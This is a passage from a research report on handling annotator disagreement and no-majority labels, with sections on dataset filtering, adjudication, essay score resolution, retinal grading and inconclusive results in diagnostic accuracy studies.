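| 7-0 and 6-1 | 84.6% | 0.8 |
| 7-0, 6-1 and 5-2 | 85.1% | 0.8 |
| All images | 84.5% | 1.1 |

Wei and colleagues write that removing images with a 4-3 vote may slightly improve performance. The 0.6-point gain is smaller than the variation between the ten training runs, so it is also compatible with no effect. The model trained only on unanimous images did worst, so the stricter filter clearly hurt performance. The sets differed in size, so the experiment does not show whether the cause was the loss of contested images in particular or just having fewer images.

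The third experiment found a cost that an average score would have hidden. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, studied images of street scenes for training pedestrian detectors. They considered the question of whether a marked figure is a human being, which annotators could answer with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". If u is the share of "can't tell" answers and y is the share of "yes" among the others, their measure of ambiguity is

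ambiguity = 1 − (1 − u) × |2y − 1|

A unanimous "yes" scores 0, while an even split or a vote in which nobody can tell scores 1. The researchers removed training examples that scored 0.65 or more. A 2-1 vote scores 0.67, so this threshold also excludes some items with a majority. They had no actual votes for the images, so they used a model's estimates of how annotators would have answered.

The detector trained on the reduced data did better on most of the test data, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. It did worse on heavily occluded people, such as pedestrians partly hidden behind a car. Annotators find these people hard to recognise, so removing ambiguous examples had removed a disproportionate number of them. The detector also found a slightly smaller share of the pedestrians in every test, with the most noticeable drop for occluded people. In a driver assistance system, missing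 a person is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

The three studies differ in their data and tasks as well as their results. Leonardelli and colleagues kept the training sets the same size, and contested tweets made up a third of the full training data. Only about a sixth of the pathology images had the closest possible vote, so removing them changed less. Whether a tweet is offensive depends partly on the reader, so a 3-2 label may be a poor guide to how a new reader would react. Whether a figure behind a car is a person does not depend on who is looking, and a detector needs such examples even if annotators cannot be sure about them.

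Discarding is most defensible when clear items are plentiful and the contested ones do not cluster in a category that the system must handle. Schwirten and colleagues recommend looking at examples and checking which properties are overrepresented among ambiguous items before removing any. Measuring performance separately on the affected category would show whether the removal did harm.

These experiments used small models by today's standards, and newer work has mostly tested alternatives to removing items. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) removes suspect votes but keeps the item. Its statistical model uses information about annotators' backgrounds to separate careless answers from systematic differences between groups. Classifiers trained on its output significantly outperformed those trained on labels from traditional methods. In the enthymeme paper, using soft labels instead of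 majority labels raised accuracy from 66.9% to 68.9% on 149 test tweets, a gain of about three tweets. Neither experiment shows what happens when a current language model is trained without the no-majority items.

### Flagging

A flag is more useful if it records why the label is in doubt. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, 57 of 1,500 questions passed one stage of review as valid tests of a particular risk, but reviewers at the next stage found that they did not fit that risk. A senior researcher removed 21 because the question was faulty and kept 36 with a flag showing that they fitted more than one category. For the no-majority items, where all three workers disagreed (152 of 3,600, or 4.2%), the senior researcher instead chose a label for each.

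Another option is to train a model to sort items into the usual classes plus an extra one, called "complicated" or "disagreement". Jiang and de Marneffe review earlier attempts. In 2018, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues added a "complicated" class to sentiment analysis, but their models reached an F1 of only 0.16 on it. In later work on the CommitmentBank, a dataset of naturally occurring discourse adapted for language inference, a standard BERT model reached an F1 of 0.62 on the "disagreement" class. *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding* (Zhang, 2021) describes an ensemble of models that imitates annotators with different tendencies, which raised the score to 0.665.

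Jiang and de Marneffe tried the same with MNLI and set different thresholds for pairs with 100 votes and pairs with five.

| Label | Rule with 100 votes | Rule with five votes |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three usual answers | More than 80 votes for it | All five votes for it |
| "Complicated" | Fewer than 60 votes for the leading answer | At least two votes each for two answers |
| Left out | Anything in between | Anything else, such as 4-1 or 3-1-1 |

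The five-vote rule puts 3-2 votes, which have a majority, in the same class as 2-2-1 votes, which do not. The researchers also discarded hundreds of items that fell between the classes, so that the model would learn from clear examples of agreement and disagreement.

Their model reached an F1 of 0.62 on the "complicated" class, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 on the ordinary labels. In its best run, it recognised 492 of the 771 complicated test items and gave the other 279 an ordinary label. It rarely confused the ordinary labels with one another.

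### Why a disagreement class is hard to learn

Items in such a class have little in common except their votes. Jiang and de Marneffe found ten sources of disagreement in MNLI. In one pair, the first sentence is about technological advances and the second about advances in electronics, so the answer depends on how broadly one reads a word. In another, the first sentence mentions a Mughal prime minister who was Nur Jahan's father, and the second says her husband held the post. These sentences contradict each other only if they refer to the same term of office. Other pairs consist of questions, which are neither true nor false. A model would have to learn roughly ten different patterns from examples with the same label.

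The same source of ambiguity doesn't always split annotators. In some MNLI pairs, the only ambiguity comes from a small detail added in the second sentence. When that detail was "said the report", 97 of 100 annotators ignored it and answered that the first sentence entailed the second, but only seven did so when it was "all year round". In each of the ten categories, between 0% and 25% of the pairs had at least 80 matching votes. Even a model that recognised an ambiguity perfectly would still have to predict how many people would notice it or care.

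The number of votes causes a further problem. The table below shows where an item with two plausible answers would end up under Jiang and de Marneffe's rules, assuming annotators vote independently.

| How people are divided | Votes | "Complicated" | Ordinary label | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-50 | 5 | 63% | 6% | 31% |
| 50-50 | 100 | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| 70-30 | 5 | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| 70-30 | 100 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
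| 90-10 | 5 | 8% | 59% | 33% |
| 90-10 | 100 | 0% | Over 99% | Under 1% |

With five votes, two items that divide people in the same way can easily get different labels. The model then receives contradictory examples, with no indication of which label is due to chance. Consistent with this, the F1 for "complicated" was 0.68 on test items with 100 votes and 0.60 on those with five. The two sets also contain different items, so the number of votes may not explain the whole gap.

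Leonardelli and colleagues also found, in preliminary experiments, that BERT did poorly both at separating ambiguous tweets from clear ones and at labelling tweets as "offensive", "not offensive" or "ambiguous".

### Several accepted labels

A dataset can list every label that had substantial support instead of putting all disputed items into one class. Jiang and de Marneffe accepted any label with at least 20 of 100 votes, or at least two of five, and trained a second model to predict the whole list. With five votes, a 2-2-1 split gets two labels, and no item can get three because that would take at least six votes.

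Listing every accepted label shows which answers competed. A model trained on these lists found 83% of the accepted labels, averaged across the three answers. It predicted the exact list for 46% of items with two accepted labels, compared with 30% for a model trained on vote shares, whose predictions the researchers converted into lists. On items with one accepted label, it was right less often than the vote-share model (69% compared with 78%). The list also doesn't show how strong each side was, since a 55-45 vote and a 78-22 vote produce the same two labels.

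A list built from votes cannot show whether the annotators would accept each other's answers. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic online comments, reviewed their own disagreements and often found that their different answers were all correct. Depending on the question, all annotators had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments. After the researchers corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Items with compatible answers are better described as having several accepted labels than as disputed, as with the Malaysian prompts for which people approved of more than one response.

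### Unsure votes and released votes

Annotators can also flag an item. The "unclear" option in MSciNLI and the "can't tell" option in the pedestrian study keep people from guessing. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), a collection of annotated song segments, marks a segment as uncertain if at least one annotator flagged it. But 158 segments have four annotators and 2,238 have only one, and segments with more annotators are more likely to be marked. If each annotator had a 10% chance of flagging a segment, 34% of those with four annotators would be marked, compared with 10% of those with one. Reporting the number of flags alongside the number of annotators would avoid this.

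The same dataset labels 2-2 votes on toxicity as "toxic" because that is the more cautious answer, but its creators kept the complete annotation records. In *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a dataset of arguments in Switzerland's national languages, an adjudicator settled 107 ties, and the creators release every annotator's original votes along with the final labels. Users who disagree with the convention or the adjudicator's choices can replace those decisions.

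The options differ in what they leave for later users:

| What the published dataset contains | Is the item still there? | Can users see which answers competed? | Can users apply a different voting rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only items with a majority | No | No | No |
| A blank label for items without a majority | Yes | No | No |
| A disagreement class | Yes | No | No |
| A list of accepted labels | Yes | Yes | No |
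| Every vote | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A user can easily filter flagged items out of a dataset, but cannot restore items that the publisher deleted. Publishing votes that a project has already paid for adds little expense, although the project may need to protect the annotators' privacy. A project can also discard items and still publish the votes on them. HateCheck excludes 173 cases from its test, but Röttger and colleagues released the annotations for those cases so that others can check the decision. *AURA-Eval*, which dropped eight of its 251 sampled items, recorded the remaining annotators' votes separately from the final labels.

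Even when a dataset includes the votes on items without a majority, researchers may not use them. Meissner and colleagues argue for training on the distribution of votes, and built a training set from the SNLI and MNLI pairs with five votes. The size of this set equals the number of pairs with a gold label minus those kept for testing, so they apparently left out the pairs without a majority, although a vote distribution doesn't require one.

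## Asking more raters or an adjudicator

A project team can send a disputed item to adjudication, where somebody judges it again, instead of discarding it. The team has to decide which items to send back, who judges them, what the judges see and when to stop.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm with the graders in Thailand's screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes. The study needed reference grades to judge both, so it sent an image to two retinal specialists if the algorithm and the grader disagreed and either the algorithm or the grader had found moderate disease or worse. The specialists first graded the image independently. If their grades differed, they took turns revising them, and each could see the other's grade and comments.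 If they still disagreed after grading the image three times each, a senior specialist decided alone.

Other projects use different triggers. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a survey in northern Egypt, sent an image to a consultant whenever its three graders disagreed, even if the vote was 2-1. When raters give numerical scores, the trigger is usually a gap of a certain size. In *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, three raters scored chatbot answers to patients' questions. They discussed an answer if their scores on any criterion were at least two points apart, and turned to a fourth expert if they could not agree. For smaller gaps, the researchers averaged the scores.

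A project can also adjudicate only the disagreements that affect its results. *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management*, a benchmark for AI assistants, did so for 24 conversations whose overall result depended on which rater was right. This left just 61 individual ratings to reconsider. But the paper's primary author settled them alone and could see both sets of earlier ratings.

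If a new rater cannot see the earlier votes, the new vote is independent evidence and the project can count it with the others. Seeing the earlier votes may help the rater notice an overlooked detail, but the rater may also defer to the majority or to a senior colleague. Either way, agreement statistics should use the ratings from before any discussion, because a discussion that continues until everyone agrees will produce perfect agreement. The chatbot comparison and *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality* both followed this practice. The latter planned to call a third rater for gaps of two points but never needed one.

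### When another vote helps

After a 1-1-1 split on a question with three answers, a fourth vote always gives 2-1-1, which is not a majority. Under a plurality rule, the label is then whatever the fourth annotator answered. If 60% of people would answer A, the label will be A 60% of the time, the same as asking only one person. A majority requires a fifth vote that matches the fourth. With the earlier shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, this happens 46% of the time, and the majority is for A in 78% of those cases.

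On a yes/no question, a fifth vote settles a 2-2 split even if the population is evenly divided. A stricter rule is to continue until one answer is three votes ahead. If a share p of people would give the more popular answer, the probability that this answer wins is

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

The table shows what happens after a 2-2 split if annotators vote independently.

| How people are divided | Average number of further votes | Chance that the more popular answer wins |
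|---|---|---|
| 90-10 | 3.7 | 99.9% |
| 80-20 | 4.8 | 98.5% |
| 60-40 | 8.1 | 77.1% |
| 50-50 | 9.0 | Neither answer is more popular |

Extra votes work well if the original split arose by chance. If raters are evenly divided, adding votes until one answer leads takes the most votes and still produces an arbitrary label. A project can prevent this by setting a maximum number of votes in advance and recording the vote shares instead of a single label if no answer is far enough ahead by then.

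A project needs fewer votes if it collects extra ones only where they can change the label. Suppose each annotator has a 90% chance of giving the answer that most people would give to a yes/no question. Collecting three votes on each of 1,000 items takes 3,000 votes. Collecting two votes, and a third only where the first two differ, takes about 2,180 and produces the same labels, because a third vote cannot overturn two matching ones.

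The 180 third votes could instead go to new items. On the disputed items, they produce 162 correct labels, 72 more than the 90 from coin tosses. On 180 new items with one vote each, they would add 162 correct labels and 18 wrong ones. For training data, the new items may well be more useful, especially if the project can drop the disputed ones. In a test set, better labels are often more useful than extra items, because wrong labels count against models that answer correctly. If people are divided 60-40 on the disputed items, the gain over coin tosses shrinks from 72 correct labels to 18.

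Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, used their experts' time where a few labels could have a large effect. Specialists adjudicated the 3,737 retinal images used to tune an algorithm, while about 1.67 million training images kept their ordinary grades. The AUC for detecting moderate disease or worse rose from 0.942 for an earlier model to 0.986. But the researchers also used more training images, a higher resolution and a newer network, so the gain doesn't show how much adjudication contributed.

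### Turning two scores into one

Educational testing has long dealt with a similar problem, because two raters score an essay but the student needs one score. In the English exam described in *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, the final score is the average of the two unless they are too far apart. Testing agencies have several ways to resolve larger gaps. Suppose two raters give an essay 2 and 5, a third gives it 4, and the pass mark is 4.

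| Method | Rule | Final score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater mean | Average the two original scores | (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5 | Fail |
| Parity | Average all three scores | (2 + 5 + 4) / 3 = 3.67 | Fail |
| Tertium quid | Average the third score and the original score closer to it | (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5 | Pass |
| Expert replacement | Use only the third score, given by an expert | 4 | Pass |

Tertium quid, Latin for "a third something", averages the third rater's score with the closer of the first two and discards the other. The method is appealing because the third score seems to show which of the first two was wrong, an assumption known as the "third rater fallacy". If two raters give an essay 2 and 5 and a third gives 4, tertium quid produces 4.5. But if the essay deserves 3.5, the first two raters were equally far off, and the third score only determines which of their scores is discarded.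 If the third rater had given 3, the final score would have been 2.5. That one-point change in one rating moves the final score by two points, compared with a third of a point under parity, which averages all three scores.

Suppose that three equally accurate raters make independent, normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, and that the first two scores differ by two standard deviations of that error. The expected squared error is then 0.33 for parity, 0.50 for the rater mean, 0.79 for tertium quid and 1.00 for replacement with the third rater's score.

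Under these assumptions, tertium quid does worse than not calling a third rater. It can do better if large gaps mostly come from blunders, such as scoring the wrong essay, because it usually discards the mistaken score. Expert replacement is more accurate than the rater mean only if the expert's error variance is less than half that of an ordinary rater.

### What comparisons have found

Johnson and colleagues (2000) tested four common methods in *The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability*. They found that the choice of method may affect the percentage of papers that pass, and that some methods may artificially inflate reliability, the consistency between raters. Tertium quid can do this because it discards whichever original score is further from the third, so the remaining two scores agree better than the original two did. In the example, it replaces a gap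 of three points with a gap of one.

Elosua Oliden (2022) compared the rater mean, parity and tertium quid on a writing test used in a professional context. Tertium quid did best on measures of reliability, but its scores were less consistent with the idea that the test measures a single ability. Because tertium quid may inflate reliability, its higher reliability is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

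*Exploring the Impacts of Different Score Resolution Procedures on Person Fit* (Wind and Walker, 2020) examined person fit, which is how well each student's scores match the pattern a statistical model predicts. On two writing assessments, person fit differed substantially depending on whether disagreements between raters were resolved by tertium quid, by parity, by the testing programme's own method or not at all.

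These studies compare ways of combining scores, whereas Hill (2001), in *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, asked whether a third reading is worth the cost. More than 1,500 students in Pennsylvania each wrote four essays, and two teams of three raters scored every essay. This let Hill apply the same rule to both teams' scores and check whether the results matched.

| Comparison of the two teams | No third reading | Third reading after any disagreement |
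|---|---|---|
| Essays read a third time | 0% | 79% |
| Correlation between the teams' scores | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average difference in total score | 2.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Essays passed by one team and failed by the other | 14.0% | 13.3% |

After adjudication, the share of essays on which the teams' totals were within two points of each other rose from 56% to 68%. Most of this gain was an artefact, because adjudication almost always produced even totals, which made small differences more likely. When Hill simply rounded odd totals up to even numbers, with no third reading, the share rose to 64%.

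Hill then tried a third reading only for essays that had narrowly failed. It covered 19% of essays, and the teams reached opposite verdicts on 12%. Without a third reading, they disagreed on 18% of essays if both raters had to pass an essay and on 14% if one was enough. The choice between those two rules had a larger effect on students. Both teams failed 33% of essays under the stricter rule and 18% under the more lenient one.

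When Hill combined three essays per student, the teams reached opposite verdicts on only 8% to 9% of students, even without third readings. This takes more reading in total, so the comparison is not between equal amounts of reading, but a new essay provides information about the student that rereading the old one cannot.

### What a disagreement rule misses

Two raters can agree and both be wrong. In *When raters disagree, then what* (2002), Myford and Wolfe studied the Test of Spoken English, which used a third rater to resolve discrepancies. They found that this procedure can miss other anomalous ratings, and they recommend adding a fit analysis, which flags suspicious patterns of scores for an expert to review, even when no two raters clearly disagree.

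The Thai retinal study shows how large this effect can be. Where the algorithm and the grader agreed, the researchers mostly used the shared grade as the correct one, so disease both had missed did not count as an error. They also sent a random 5% of these images to the specialists and used the results to estimate sensitivity, the share of moderate or worse disease found, as if the specialists had judged every image. The graders' sensitivity fell from 73.4% to 61.1%, and the algorithm's fell from 96.8% to 86.2%. A project that relabels disputed items should therefore also check a random sample of undisputed ones.

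Linacre (1998), in *Rating, Judges and Fairness*, describes two severe raters who both give a low score. Because they agree, nobody reviews the score, and it counts the same as one from two lenient raters. Linacre also argues that bringing in a third rater when two disagree changes how people score. Disagreement creates extra work and can lead to raters losing their jobs, so they avoid the ends of the scale.

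*Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement* (2002), also by Linacre, uses a small invented dataset to show that ratings never differing by more than one point can look highly reliable but contain less independent information. The example does not measure how often real raters behave this way.

Adjudication can also be unfair if only some of the work gets a second reading. Palermo reports in *The Quest for Consistency* that state testing programmes in the United States typically have a second rater score 10% to 20% of written answers, mainly to measure agreement. Suppose Casey and Leila give answers of similar quality. Two raters score Casey's answer 0 and 1, and a supervisor settles on 1. Leila's answer gets only one reading and a 0. The supervisor could instead have given Casey a 0, but the two students would still have gone through different procedures.

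Palermo recommends giving every answer two readings and resolving all discrepancies, or adjusting the scores statistically. If that is too expensive, the programme can mix in answers that experts have already scored, use them to find inaccurate raters, and rescore the answers those raters handled.

### Estimating how severe each rater is

The many-facet Rasch model corrects for differences between raters across the whole dataset instead of resolving each disagreement separately. A common version is

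ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the score one step lower. B is the student's ability, D is the difficulty of the task, C is the severity of the rater, and F_k is the difficulty of reaching score k from the score below. All four are in logits, the unit of log-odds.

Suppose a student has an ability of 1, and D and F_k are 0. With a lenient rater, whose severity is −0.5, the log-odds of the higher of the two scores are 1.5, which is an 82% chance. With a severe rater, whose severity is 0.5, the log-odds are 0.5, which is a 62% chance. Under the model, these raters should therefore disagree fairly often, and a low score from the severe rater is weaker evidence of low ability than one from the lenient rater.

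In *The raters' differences in Arabic writing rubrics*, five raters scored 15 essays, and their severity had a standard deviation of 0.46 logits. Two raters one standard deviation on either side of the average would differ by 0.92 logits, so for the same essay, the more lenient rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores would be about 2.5 times the other's. The study is too small to treat this as a typical value.

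If each pair of raters scores a different school, low scores at one school could reflect severe raters or weak students, and the model can't separate the two. Linacre (1998) suggests rotating the pairs or having all raters score some of the same essays. Assigning students to raters at random also works, because each rater then gets a comparable group.

The corrected scores depend on the model being roughly right. Its basic form assumes that a rater is equally severe towards every essay, so it cannot represent a rater who is strict about grammar but generous about weak arguments. The model would also do little to resolve a preference pair on which half the annotators like short answers and half like long ones, because neither group is more severe.

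*Two Methods for the Practical Analysis of Rating Data* (2003) warned that neither models of this kind nor the simpler approach of trusting a single rating had been very successful in practice.

### Majority, discussion and arbitration in retinal grading

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covers the evidence for 36 approved systems that analyse eye images. Of 167 datasets used to measure diagnostic accuracy, 17% had one grader per image, 26% had two and 25% had three or more, while the number was not specified for the rest. The studies resolved disagreements by majority vote, by discussion or by referring them to a senior clinician.

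Krause and colleagues compared a majority vote with discussion. Three retinal specialists graded images for retinopathy on a five-point scale, then discussed every image on which they had disagreed until they reached consensus. The comparison covers 1,813 images, including those on which the specialists were unanimous or split 2-1, so it does not measure no-majority items alone.

| Consensus grade | Images | Majority gave the same grade | Majority gave a lower grade | Majority gave a higher grade |
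|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,478 | 1,469 | – | 9 |
| Mild | 125 | 62 | 58 | 5 |
| Moderate | 144 | 118 | 25 | 1 |
| Severe | 50 | 36 | 13 | 1 |
| Proliferative | 16 | 15 | 1 | – |

Discussion changed the grade of 113 images, raising the severity in 97. Of the 210 images with moderate disease or worse by consensus, the majority had graded 25 (11.9%) below moderate.

Some early signs of retinopathy are tiny and easy to miss, which makes a majority vote risky. Suppose each specialist has a 40% chance of noticing a faint lesion. A majority of three will find it 35% of the time, and a majority of eleven only 25% of the time, so more votes make the result worse. In a discussion, one specialist can point the lesion out to the others. If they always accept a correct observation, a group of three will find it 78% of the time.

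Discussion also exposed unclear boundaries between grades. The specialists settled many of their initial disagreements by agreeing on more precise definitions. When unclear criteria cause the splits, rewriting the criteria can be cheaper than adding raters. The National Center for the Improvement of Educational Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes a rubric that required a "thorough and accurate explanation". The revised version instead specified the required concept and two supporting details. Such changes improved agreement by up to 30%.

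The 11.9% figure depends on the consensus being correct. The same three specialists produced both sets of grades, and a confident colleague could have persuaded the others of a mistake. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), five panels of three specialists adjudicated the same 499 images, one panel in person and four through an online tool. The online panels' grades agreed closely with the in-person panel's, with weighted kappas from 0.921 to 0.963. The result of a discussion therefore seems to depend little on who takes part, although these kappas also include images that were easy to grade. Panels that used a rubric based on specific image features needed fewer rounds to agree.

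*Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018) compared majority voting with senior arbitration, in which a third, senior reader settles disagreements between two others. Experienced readers graded 129 eyes on a 12-step scale and then repeated the whole process. Majority voting had the highest weighted kappa between the two rounds, but it left 11% of eyes ungradable, compared with 1.5% under arbitration. If those eyes were excluded from the kappa calculation, the higher kappa may partly reflect an easier set of images. The researchers recommend arbitration because it loses less data.

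### Merging grades to guarantee a majority

In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (2022), Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues describe a different way to remove full splits. Three specialists without special training in grading judged 670 eyes on the five-point scale. They split 1-1-1 on 28 eyes (4%) and settled these by teleconference. Afterwards, the researchers merged the original grades into two classes, "not referable" (no or mild disease) and "referable" (moderate disease or worse), which gave every eye a majority.

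| Votes | Eyes with five grades | Eyes with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 3-0 | 385 | 588 |
| 2-1 | 256 | 81 |
| 1-1-1 | 28 | 0 |

Merging makes sense if the only decision is whether to refer the patient, because a dispute between "none" and "mild" doesn't affect it. But a majority in the merged vote can still be wrong. Two patients had scars from earlier laser treatment, and for each of their eyes, one specialist chose none, one mild and one moderate. The merged vote is 2-1 against referral for both patients. In the teleconference, the specialists settled on moderate disease for one patient, which requires referral, and mild disease for the other. Clinicians generally treat such scars as a sign of proliferative disease, the most severe grade. The specialists disagreed mainly because they were unsure how to grade treated eyes, which a written rule could have settled.

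The merged label also hides differences that matter for care. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues note that screening every two years may be enough for patients without retinopathy, while those with mild disease need it every year. Patients with moderate disease may need only monitoring, but those with proliferative disease may need urgent treatment. Clinics with few specialists may want to refer only severe cases, but they cannot raise the referral threshold if the dataset has only two classes.

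Merging the grades into votes for or against referral hides how far apart the raters were. Grades of none, mild and proliferative become a 2-1 vote against referral, as do grades of mild, mild and moderate. The first set suggests that a rater made a serious mistake or that the image is unusual, while the second is an ordinary borderline case.

A project can get the same referral decisions without merging grades by taking the median (middle) of the three, because at least two of the three grades are always on the same side of the threshold as the median. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* used the median of two or three grades as its consensus. Taking the median keeps the full scale and lets the project change the threshold later. However, the median can be a grade that only one rater chose, such as "mild" when the three grades are none, mild and proliferative.

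## Indeterminate results in medicine

Medical tests sometimes give a result that is neither positive nor negative, and researchers who measure a test's accuracy have to decide how to count it. A diagnostic accuracy study compares a new test, called the index test, with the reference standard, the best available method for determining whether a patient has the disease. Sensitivity is the probability that the index test is positive in a person who has the disease, and specificity is the probability that it is negative in a person who does not.

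A clear result can be absent for several reasons, which Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, keep apart:

- A result is missing if nobody recorded one, for example because the patient refused the test.
- A result is uninterpretable if the patient had the test but nobody can read it, as with a blurred image.
- A result is intermediate if it is valid but lies between the clearly positive and clearly negative values.
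- An intermediate result is indeterminate if it leaves the probability of disease where it was before the test.

Inconclusive test results can be uninterpretable, intermediate or indeterminate. A result is indeterminate if diseased and healthy patients are equally likely to get it, which makes its likelihood ratio (the first probability divided by the second) 1. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013) point out in *Diagnostic accuracy studies* that published studies often use these terms interchangeably.

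What to do about an inconclusive result depends on its cause. If skin bacteria contaminate a urine sample, the doctor can repeat the test, but repeating a test that gave a valid intermediate value will usually give another one. An uninterpretable result can also be informative. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of ultrasound scans of the aortic valve, in which the weight of the valve, which increases with calcium deposits, was related to whether doctors could interpret the image.

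### Inconclusive tests and split panels

An inconclusive test gives a single unclear answer, but a panel can split even when every member gives a clear one. For example, two radiologists may be sure that a lump is benign while two others are sure that it is malignant. If none of the four can tell, they all agree that the case is unclear.

Unclear medical test results and no-majority items also differ in which part of the comparison is uncertain. When researchers test an AI system, the system is the index test, and the annotators' votes usually supply the reference standard. A no-majority item is therefore like a patient whose true condition is unknown, rather than one whose new test was unclear. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, suggest adding a column to the results table for patients with an unclear reference standard. Such patients can be very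 rare in medicine, where an operation or a biopsy often establishes the true condition, but preference data have no equivalent procedure.

The comparison between indeterminate test results and items without a majority label holds best for the effect of excluding them. Patients with intermediate results may be at an early stage of a disease, so a study that excludes them tests mostly people who are clearly ill or clearly healthy. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that this can make a test look more accurate than it is, an effect known as spectrum bias. A benchmark that drops the items its annotators could not agree on can overstate a model's accuracy in the same way.

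The analogy with medical tests holds less well when the measurement is repeated. Repeating a test that gave a valid intermediate result should give the same result, but a new panel of annotators may well reach a majority on an item that split the first panel by chance.

### The 3×2 table

Suppose that a study tests 100 people with a disease and 100 without it, with these results:

| Index test | Disease | No disease |
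|---|---|---|
| Positive | 85 | 10 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 15 |
| Negative | 5 | 75 |

This is a 3×2 table. The usual 2×2 table has no row for inconclusive results, so researchers who use it have to leave these 25 people out or move them to another row. Their choice changes the test's apparent accuracy:

| Treatment of inconclusive results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 85/90 = 94.4% | 75/85 = 88.2% |
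| Count them all as positive | 95/100 = 95% | 75/100 = 75% |
| Count them all as negative | 85/100 = 85% | 90/100 = 90% |
| Count them all as errors | 85/100 = 85% | 75/100 = 75% |

The last row is the intention-to-diagnose rule, which treats an inconclusive result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. No doctor could follow this rule, since it requires knowing who is ill, but it gives the worst case for the test's accuracy. A clinic could count all inconclusive results as negative, or count them all as positive, for example by sending everyone with an unclear result for further tests.

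Keeping the middle row also preserves information about the patients in it. The likelihood ratio of an inconclusive result is 10% divided by 15%, or 0.67, so these results are intermediate rather than strictly indeterminate. In this study, 40% of the people with an inconclusive result had the disease, compared with 89% of those who tested positive and 6% of those who tested negative.

Shinkins and colleagues recommend handling inconclusive results according to how doctors will use the test. In their example, a study of CT urography (a scan of the urinary tract) as a test for bladder cancer, about 15% of the scans were valid but inconclusive. Because missing a cancer is so serious, these patients would still need a bladder examination with a rigid scope, so it makes sense to count their results as positive.

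| Measure | Inconclusive scans excluded | Inconclusive scans counted as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94% | 95% |
| Specificity | 100% | 83% |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 99% | 58% |
| Share of negative results that are correct | 98% | 98% |

Excluding these scans would have made the test look almost perfect, although about two in five of the patients sent for further examination did not have cancer. Another five of the study's 747 scans were technical failures. The researchers left these out of the calculations because the failures were unrelated to whether the patient had cancer, but they reported how many there were and why.

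A study can also exclude inconclusive results and report the test yield, the share of results it kept. In the worked example, the yield is 175 out of 200, or 87.5%. Shinkins and colleagues are wary of this solution because readers may look only at the familiar sensitivity and specificity, and later reviews that pool many studies usually consider only those two measures.

### The dispute over heart scans

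The best-known application of the intention-to-diagnose rule is to CT coronary angiography, a scan that shows whether the heart's arteries have narrowed. The reference standard is conventional angiography, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the arteries. According to Stahlmann and colleagues, 40% of studies evaluating the scan leave out missing and inconclusive results.

*Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (Schütz, 2013), a doctoral thesis based on a 2012 paper with Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey, measured how much this matters. The three researchers found 120 eligible studies, but only 26, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to fill in both a 2×2 and a 3×2 table. They pooled the results of these 26 studies using each type of table.

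| Pooled measure | 2×2 table | 3×2 table with intention-to-diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| AUC | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Likelihood ratio of a negative result | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The share of diseased patients the scan failed to identify rises from 1.8% to 7.3%. Schütz concludes that the lower figures more realistically reflect how well the scan works in practice.

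Ma and colleagues (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, replied that intention-to-diagnose is itself biased. They treat an unusable scan as missing data and assume it is missing at random, meaning that the chance of an unusable scan may depend on whether the patient has the disease, but not on what the scan would have shown. The usable scans are then a fair sample within both the diseased and the healthy group, so excluding the rest does not distort sensitivity or specificity. If the 25 inconclusive results in the worked example came from samples a laboratory lost by accident, 94.4% would be the better estimate of the test's sensitivity, and 85% would be too low.

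They tested this on simulated data for a test with a true sensitivity of 70% and a true specificity of 90%, with a random 10% of results missing. Intention-to-diagnose underestimated sensitivity by 12.6% of its true value and specificity by 11.9%, giving estimates of about 61% and 79%. Excluding the missing results gave nearly unbiased estimates of both.

Exclusion can still distort the estimate of how common the disease is. If healthy patients have unusable scans more often than diseased ones, removing these scans leaves too high a proportion of diseased patients. In a simulation where 10% of diseased and 20% of healthy patients had no usable result, exclusion inflated the prevalence estimate by 9.6%. The error also affects the estimated probability that a patient with a positive result is ill, which depends on prevalence.

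The model that Ma and colleagues propose corrects for this by using every patient to estimate prevalence, but only those with a clear result to estimate accuracy. For a single study, it looks for the values that maximise

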